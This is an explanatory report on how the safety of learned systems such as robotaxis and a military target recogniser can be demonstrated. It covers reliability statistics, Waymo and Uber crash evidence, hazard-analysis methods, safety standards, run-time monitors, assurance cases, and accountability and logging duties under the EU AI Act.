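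Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which combines an initial belief with the test results. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, a system therefore has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To have the same chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first complete a billion failure-free hours of testing.

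Engineers disagree about what to do with this result. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe practitioners who reject failure probabilities for design faults because nobody can measure them and people are tempted to deceive themselves with a number. The best reply is that somebody still has to decide whether a system is safe enough, and that nobody can compare two methods of assurance without asking which leads to fewer accidents. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit. The reliability that testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not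 in every case.

The case for measuring target recognition is strong, because a few thousand good trials can reveal a miss rate of 1 per cent, or even 0.1 per cent. Those rates are millions of times higher than the aviation figure, although they are per target and the aviation figure is per hour. Trials cannot verify claims about rare combinations of errors, such as the system labelling a farm lorry as a launcher and the operator failing to notice, leading to a strike.

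### The road-mileage calculation

Self-driving cars raise the same problem, but better statistics are available because governments record how often human drivers crash. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to support three claims. They used 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

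| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

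The first row uses the failure-free formula again. The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance that the test detects the improvement. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, detecting a difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first figure in the table and about 500 years to cover the largest figure in the table. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

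They treated the rate for human drivers as known and fixed, which makes the test look easier than it is. Many crashes go unreported, and the American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

### Waymo reaches the mileage

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than its human baseline, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the baseline rate. The count of 3 could be low by chance, but its 95 per cent interval ends just below 9, which would still be a reduction of about 85 per cent.

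The comparison depends on how Waymo built the human baseline. The baseline uses police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. These choices bring the human operational profile closer to Waymo's, although the data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

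The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. The difference was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. The researchers had to judge from each description whether a person would have reported the crash. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

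Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. It killed a person in one car and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. If testers count that death, the failure-free figure of 275 million miles no longer applies, and the one-failure formula requires about 435 million miles.

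The same crash is part of a dispute over which human drivers to use as the baseline. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written with Hunter College, compares Waymo with New York's professional taxi and ride-hail drivers instead of all motorists, and puts Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 1.5 times theirs. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, calls this wrong and notes that the San Francisco crash makes up a third of the statistical case. Three crashes are too few to settle the matter. Allowing only for chance in that count, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, and the two groups also drive in different cities. But professional drivers are a reasonable baseline for a taxi service, since they are the people it would replace.

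Other critics think any comparison with average drivers sets too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, since the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. One stricter comparison uses newer cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles from 2018 to 2021. Waymo reports that its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

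In January 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued that the question was unresolved. It remains unresolved for deaths, but the evidence on injuries is now strong for the city streets where Waymo operates, and the IIHS results are consistent with it. This evidence does not cover snow or motorways. It also pools many software versions, so it describes Waymo's record better than it describes the latest release.

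### Claiming more from fewer trials

Few systems will ever have 271 million miles of evidence, especially before anyone uses them. Engineers can support a stronger claim with fewer real trials in several ways, each of which replaces some of the missing trials with an assumption.

Simulation is the most common. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the drivers. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Computers can run millions of such tests, but Littlewood and Strigini, in their 2011 article, warn that the doubt then moves to the simulator and to the program that decides whether each answer was right. A cautious tester can put a number on part of this doubt by assuming that the system fails whenever the simulator is unrealistic:

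P(failure) ≤ P(failure | simulator realistic) + P(simulator unrealistic).

Three million simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit of about one in a million on the first term. If one real encounter in 100 contains something the simulator can't reproduce, the upper limit on the total is still about 1 per cent, and more simulated runs won't lower it.

Importance sampling tests rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then weights the failures to correct for this. If a situation x occurs with probability f(x) in use and q(x) in the test, each failure in that situation has a weight of f(x)/q(x). Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is partly hidden by smoke, and the tester uses smoke in half of 10,000 simulated runs. The recogniser fails in 50 of the 5,000 runs with smoke and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure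 rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to produce 50 such failures.

The method assumes that the tester knows where the failures are. In this example, 5,000 perfect runs without smoke only put an upper limit of about 0.06 per cent on the failure rate in clear air, which is 60 times the estimate. The estimate is wrong if the recogniser has an unsuspected weakness in clear air, or if smoke is more common in battle than the tester assumed.

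Bayesian methods let an assessor count earlier evidence about the design, as safety arguments that combine tests with design evidence also do. The danger is that a convenient initial belief does most of the work. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this by asking the assessor for only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and then assuming the least favourable beliefs consistent with it. After n trials without failure, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than a target p is at least

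θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With a target of 0.001 and an ε of 0.0001, an assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the system is at least as good as ε needs 830 failure-free trials to be 95 per cent sure that it meets the target. An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure beforehand needs 3,270, more than the ordinary failure-free test requires. The Bayesian and ordinary results aren't strictly comparable, because the Bayesian result is a probability about this particular system, while ordinary confidence describes how often the test would pass a system that misses the target.

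The 90 per cent figure needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded all n times it was used. The expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes give about 92 per cent. But the ten earlier products must be similar to the new one, and each must have been in use long enough to show that it met the target, a record that a defence supplier building its first learned recogniser does not have.

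Redundancy means using several components in the hope that they won't fail together. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, a majority vote fails about three times in a trillion, provided that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show that the claim depends entirely on this independence, and that testing can't confirm it at such low failure rates. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

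The same applies to a recogniser that combines infrared with radar. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of targets. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same target once in 10,000 encounters. But if all the misses occur among the hardest tenth of targets, where each sensor misses 10 per cent, both miss once in 1,000. A second sensor can still greatly reduce misses, especially if it fails under different conditions. But to show that the pair misses fewer than one target in 1,000 without assuming independence, testers have to run both sensors on the same targets, and they again need 2,995 trials without a joint miss.

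## How is a system shown to be safe?

To show that a system is safe, engineers work out how it could harm people, add safeguards, and present evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Reliability tests provide only some of that evidence, because a system can meet its specification and still cause harm.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case in which a Navy aircraft launched a live missile during a test, although no component had failed. The pilot, who was ferrying missiles, followed the test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software launched a live missile instead.

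A system can also fail often without hurting anyone, like a recogniser that shows nothing when the image is poor, as long as the crew doesn't mistake a blank screen for empty ground.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had detected.

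| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
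| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The software first detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But whenever its label for her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. The design also didn't allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

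Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash within set limits, not just to make a crash less severe.

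When that second began, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests of the car's brakes on that road imply a stopping distance of about 21 metres, not counting any delay in the brakes. Immediate full braking might not have prevented the crash, but the impact would have been much slower than the actual 39 miles an hour.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

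Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The changing labels were errors, and a better classifier might have saved Herzberg's life. But anyone testing experimental software should expect it to misclassify things, so safety depended on what the car would do when that happened. Uber relied on the operator, who was looking at a phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber's test division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety management but lacked experience in it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had sometimes met people crossing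 mid-block, so the company could have foreseen the hazard.

After the crash, Uber updated the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Finding hazards before an accident

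Older methods of hazard analysis look for things that can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list each part of the system, the ways it can fail and the worst consequences. They score each failure for severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D), usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores:

risk priority number = S × O × D.

A camera lens that frosts over might score 6 × 4 × 3, or 72. A fault that releases a weapon by accident might score 10 × 1 × 4, or 40, and get less attention even though it is far more dangerous.

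A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. For a strike on a farm lorry, the recogniser must mislabel the lorry, the operator must accept the label, and the commander must approve the strike:

P(strike) = P(wrong label) × P(operator accepts) × P(commander approves).

If the three probabilities are 2, 5 and 10 per cent, the result is one strike per 10,000 lorries examined. That assumes the errors are independent, but everyone may be relying on the same blurred image. If the wrong label convinces the operator half the time, and the commander then approves 80 per cent of the time, the rate rises to one in 125. The analyst can include such links in the tree, but must first notice them.

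Neither method is well suited to accidents like the missile launch, in which every component does its job. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find these as well. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as civilian deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard around to get a constraint on the system.
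2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions by asking of each command whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, if someone gives it, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen, including reasons that involve no failure.

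In the Tempe crash, the missing or late command was "brake". Analysts applying STPA to the one-second delay would have asked when late braking is dangerous, and the answer is when someone is in the road. This is easy to see in hindsight, but STPA requires analysts to ask the question before the system is built. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses the same approach for a medical robot.

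Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and there is less independent support for it. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They concluded that analysts with little or no experience need more time for STPA, but that it covers more distinct software safety requirements than the other two methods, which does not prove that it leads to fewer accidents.

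STPA is also limited because it doesn't estimate how likely anything is, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) points out. It can show that a lorry might be struck, but not whether to expect this once a year or once a century. Engineers therefore still need failure rates and test results to judge the risk.

### From a mislabelled lorry to a safeguard

Suppose analysts apply STPA to a drone unit with a target recogniser. The loss is the death of civilians. If the analysis covered only the recogniser and its screen, the hazard would be a lorry labelled "launcher". In an analysis of the whole unit, the wrong label is one cause of a larger hazard, the unit treating a civilian vehicle as a military target. The constraint is that the unit must not do this, and if it does, someone must detect the mistake before anyone fires.

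In the control structure, the recogniser gives information to the operator, who can nominate a target to the commander or withdraw a nomination.

| Way a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The operator doesn't withdraw a nomination after the label changes from "launcher" to "lorry" |
| Given | The operator nominates a farm lorry |
| Too early or too late | The operator nominates the vehicle before a clearer image arrives, or withdraws the nomination after the weapon's release |
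| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | The nomination stays on a parking place after the launcher has left and a lorry has taken its place |

The analysts then look for reasons the operator might nominate a lorry. The model's training data may not have included lorries carrying long pipes. Or the label may flicker between "lorry" and "launcher" while the screen shows only the more alarming label. In that case the model and the screen could both meet their specifications, so an analysis of failures might miss the problem.

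Because a model's label for a vehicle can flicker between images, engineers could require the system to show "launcher" only if the model has given that label in at least eight of the last ten images, from two directions at least 30 degrees apart, and radar measures a length of at least 10 metres. Otherwise the system must show "unidentified vehicle". A short conventional program between the model and the screen would enforce this rule, and engineers can review it line by line. To test the whole system, they could show it civilian vehicles that resemble launchers. If it mislabels none of 299 independent examples, they can claim an error rate below 1 per cent for such vehicles with 95 per cent confidence.

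The length check rules out short lorries but not long articulated ones, and the model may make the same mistake in all ten images. The safeguard can also hide a real launcher that then fires on soldiers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a similar example of an unsafe control action, in which a check on a model's output suppresses correct answers. Its version of STPA therefore repeats the analysis after adding a safeguard.

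Some causes arise during development. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extend the control structure to include data collection and model training, and try the method on automatic emergency braking. For the recogniser, this could lead analysts to the person who decided which vehicles to photograph. The European Defence Agency's risk annex covers many such causes, including unrepresentative data and overconfident predictions, and lists the damage and countermeasures for each. But it describes most of the damage as poor performance, so a buyer still has to work out who could get hurt.

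### Why integrity levels fit learned components badly

Once engineers know the hazards, they must decide how much effort each safeguard deserves. Many safety standards use integrity levels for this, similar to aviation's development assurance levels. The general electronics standard, IEC 61508, has four. For a safeguard that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off, level 1 allows between one dangerous failure per 10 times it is needed and one per 100. Level 4 allows between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, uses levels A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still control the car.

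A higher level requires more reliable hardware and stricter methods of writing and checking software. Engineers estimate how often hardware will fail from the failure records of many identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards prescribe ways of avoiding mistakes instead, such as reviewing the code and testing every branch of the program.

These methods reveal little about a neural network. Processing a single photograph may run nearly every line of the network's program without showing how it will handle the next one. The network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, which no reviewer can match to a sentence in the requirements. Installing two copies of the network doesn't help either, since both make the same mistake. Integrity levels remain useful for the parts around the network, including the cameras, the processor and the length check.

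The US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, whose first amendment is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), rates software by how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has. Software that acts alone needs more rigorous development than software that only informs a person. The lower rating for software that only informs depends on that person catching its mistakes, as does the Airbus recogniser's low assurance level. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says that the military standard gives little detail on which safeguards each level of risk requires, and describes how to apply the car standard to military systems.

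### What the newer standards do instead

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, addresses learned components and sorts AI technology into three classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing safety standards |
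| II | Existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap |
| III | No known set of methods was sufficient when the report appeared |

Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III, although the ordinary software that runs them can be Class I. The report also grades how the system uses AI. Level A covers AI inside a safety function, and level B covers AI used only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI so that it can't affect the safety function. A Class III model is acceptable only at level D.

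The target recogniser probably belongs at level C if the length check counts as the safety function. The recogniser doesn't prevent accidents itself, but each wrong label is another case the check has to catch. The classification helps a designer decide where to put effort, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

TR 5469 is guidance, and its successor, the TS 22440 series, was still in preparation in 2026. Comments on a committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance that also covers conventional safeguards around an AI system.

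ISO PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the existing road-vehicle standards to AI. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data, then argue that their evidence is sufficient. The American standard UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) concentrates on that argument. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a guide to writing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. The standard sets no minimum driving performance, so developers have to choose suitable measures and justify them.

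### Run-time monitors and fallback modes

Because tests can't cover every situation, engineers also add monitors that watch the model while it works. Input monitors check the image, and output monitors check whether the answer is within known limits. If the model is wrong with probability p and the monitor catches a share c of its mistakes, the chance that a mistake gets through is

p × (1 − c).

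If p is 2 per cent and c is 90 per cent, p(1 − c) is 0.2 per cent. Testers have to measure c on the model's real mistakes, not on easy inputs such as random noise.

TR 5469 describes several ways to prevent harm, or to limit it once a monitor raises an alarm. A simpler controller without AI can take over, or the system can switch off. A supervising program, sometimes called a safety cage, can restrict the model to a range of safe actions. If that range is too narrow, the model just imitates the supervisor and adds nothing. Engineers can also have several networks vote, preferably with different training data, development teams and sensors, so that the networks are less likely to make the same mistake.

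A fallback works only if there is time for it:

time to detect + time to respond + time to reach a safe state < time until harm.

In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held back braking for a second. Stopping at full braking force would have taken another 2.1 seconds, so the car needed about 3.1 seconds in total. The design could therefore work only if the operator noticed the danger before the software did.

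What counts as a safe state also depends on the system. A car can often pull over, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. A drone's vehicle recogniser could show "unidentified vehicle" when its confidence is low, and the drone could return to base if its camera failed altogether. For a ship's missile-defence system, switching off during an attack may be the most dangerous option.

### How an assurance case works

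The developer now has a hazard analysis, test results, safeguards and monitors, but still has to explain why they are enough to show that the system is safe. An assurance case does this by setting out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind the argument, and the assumptions the argument rests on. Part of a case for the lorry might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its approved conditions, the system shows "launcher" for fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles that resemble launchers |
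| Argument | The model separates most of these vehicles from launchers, and the agreement rule and length check stop enough of the remaining errors |
| Evidence | A test on 299 different vehicles without a wrong label; a code review of the length check; flight trials of the radar |
| Assumptions | The test vehicles resemble those in the area of operations; the drone stays within 4 kilometres; the operators use the tested software version |

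Writing down the assumptions lets the user see when the safety case no longer applies. If the army moves the drone to a country with different lorries, the test results may no longer support the claim.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Chance and colleagues explain that engineers carry out its six stages alongside development and return to earlier stages as they learn more. AMLAS applies to models that learn from labelled examples before use.

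| Stage | Question for the recogniser |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which part of the system's safety depends on the model? |
| Safety requirements | How well must the model separate lorries from launchers, and in what conditions? |
| Data management | Do the images include the lorries that are easiest to confuse with launchers? |
| Model learning | Why did the developers choose this type of model and this way of training it? |
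| Verification | Does the model meet its requirements on images that the developers didn't use? |
| Deployment | Does it still meet them on the drone, with the real camera and monitors? |

The resulting AMLAS argument, even if sound, covers only the model. The unit is still unsafe if the screen drops the confidence scores or the radar mismeasures length, so the developer also needs a safety case for the whole system.

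### Can an assurance case mislead its authors?

The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire after refuelling in flight and crashed in Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with the defence ministry, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the danger and was full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

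Leveson generalized the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson argued that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, which is also the purpose of hazard analysis.

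Supporters of assurance cases have largely accepted the point and built it into the method. In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) ask whoever writes the case to search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. A defeater can be a counterexample to the claim, such as a mobile crane that the system labels as a launcher. It can be a flaw in the evidence, for example if the 299 test vehicles are really 20 lorries photographed repeatedly. It can also be a gap between the evidence and the claim, for example if the tests took place in summer and the claim includes snow. The writer must answer each defeater, weaken the claim, or record the doubt as unresolved.

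Searching for defeaters makes awkward facts harder to ignore, but the same people may still choose only defeaters they can answer. Answering nine out of ten also doesn't make the case 90 per cent sound, because the tenth, like the crane, may be serious enough to undermine it. A buyer can reduce the risk of selective searching by giving the search to people who gain nothing from approval and letting them run their own tests. Formal independence is not enough, however. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do the job properly.

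The Haddon-Cave review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, rather than abolishing them. Keeping them seems right, because without a written case an outsider would find it harder to see which hazards nobody had dealt with.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Some risk will remain after all this work, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. TR 5469 mentions several general criteria for this decision. Under the British principle ALARP, the developer must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The French railway principle GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. To apply GAMAB to a recogniser, testers would have to know how often crews working without one mistake lorries for launchers.

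The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard requires programmes to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the remaining risks, and a separate instruction sets out who may accept those risks. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a more senior official, and high risks to the service's head of acquisition. A representative of the users must agree to serious and high risks, which gives soldiers some say in the decision but gives the lorry driver none.

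The European Defence Agency's risk annex states that regulations are needed to define which safety risks are tolerable. The EU AI Act excludes military systems, so each country's ministry still decides which risks are tolerable for weapons.

No outside authority had to approve the risk of Uber's tests in Tempe. Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car, and the federal government's safety self-assessments were voluntary. Uber therefore accepted the risk on behalf of everyone who used the road, and it had no safety manager responsible for assessing it.

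## How can accountability be checked?

Accountability is a relationship between people or organisations, so running a model on test images cannot measure it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens described it as one in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An auditor therefore needs to know who must answer to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is poor.

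A military target recogniser involves several such relations at once. The entries here are illustrations.

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defence ministry | The test results and known weaknesses it reported | Repairs at its own cost, loss of the contract |
| Official who accepted the system | Minister and parliament | Approving it for a region and season | Removal from the post |
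| Operator | Commander | Nominating a vehicle as a target | Retraining or discipline |
| Commander | Superior officers and military courts | Ordering the strike | Loss of command, prosecution |
| State | Other states, international courts, victims | The conduct of its armed forces | Compensation |

An empty cell is a defect. For example, if nobody can question the official who approved the recogniser for winter use, that official isn't accountable for the approval, however conscientious they are. One person can't answer for everything, either. A commander who can explain why they ordered a strike can hardly explain why the developer left long lorries out of the training data.

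### Why it resists a metric

The European Defence Agency's annex of trustworthiness properties has a line for metrics under each entry. For accountability, the line reads "See related research" and cites a 2024 catalogue of accountability metrics by Xia and colleagues. For responsibility, it refers to the transparency entry, which suggests documentation, explanations of outputs, disclosure of data sources, interpretability and analysis of bias. A recogniser could do well on all of these even if nobody knew which officer had approved it. The metrics line is "None" for 14 of the 45 numbered properties, including predictability, observability and certification, and for an unnumbered entry on the autonomy of weapons.

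A ministry could still track numbers such as the share of detections with complete records, or the days between an incident and the report. If the share of complete records drops from 98 to 60 per cent, something has gone wrong. But a unit that reports no incidents may have had none or may have hidden them, and a target for fewer incidents gives units a reason to hide them. Counting punishments is no better, because a fair inquiry may find that nobody was at fault. An auditor can use such figures to decide where to look, but then has to follow individual cases.

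### What an auditor can ask for

| Check | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker at each stage | Signed approvals for the data, the acceptance test, the area of use and each strike | "The project team" approved it |
| Logs that allow someone to reconstruct a decision | The image, label, confidence, screen display and human response, with times | The log covers the software but not the people |
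| Version and data records | An identifier for the exact model in service and for its training data | A product name is the only identifier |
| Incident reporting | Written deadlines, and past reports with dates | No reports after a year of heavy use |
| Power to stop the system | An order naming who may suspend it, and the record of a drill | That person must first ask the supplier |
| A route to redress | A public address for complaints, and decisions on earlier ones | The unit that fired also judges the complaint |

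*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that many teams present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and the decisions they may make, and set out what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

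The European Defence Agency suggests including a hash in version records, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing any of the model's numbers almost certainly changes the hash. Engineers can calculate the hash after training, then recalculate it before each run and compare the two. This would expose a supplier that had quietly replaced the tested version.

### Records and reports under the EU AI Act

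The EU AI Act turns several of these checks into legal duties, although it excludes purely military systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant.

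To meet the duty, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends logging each time the model runs, giving data sets unique identifiers, and keeping records that let an engineer trace a model back to its training data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough when people and software share a task. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one to the other, when a person reviews the output, who is responsible for the final decision, and whether the system's actual role matches its official one. For example, if a recogniser is officially only an adviser but operators accept 99 per cent of its labels within two seconds, a log of the labels alone would not reveal this.

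Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* explains. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Technical documentation must stay available for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Someone who complains after eight months may therefore find that the logs of their case are gone, even though the technical documentation is still available. The Act also requires the logging period to suit the system's purpose, so a buyer of a system that can contribute to a death should ask for logs to be kept for years.

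Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, they must also tell people that a high-risk system is making or helping to make decisions about them. Without that notice, a rejected applicant might not know there was anything to challenge.

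The provider has to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
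| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

An incomplete first report is acceptable if a full one follows. The provider must investigate, but before telling the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This restriction matters for learned models because a developer who retrains a model straight after an accident, without keeping the old version, destroys the main evidence. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of reporting as both early warning and accountability.

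The logging and deployer duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other postponed requirements, in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not postpone incident reporting, so that duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that the reporting duty binds anyone yet.

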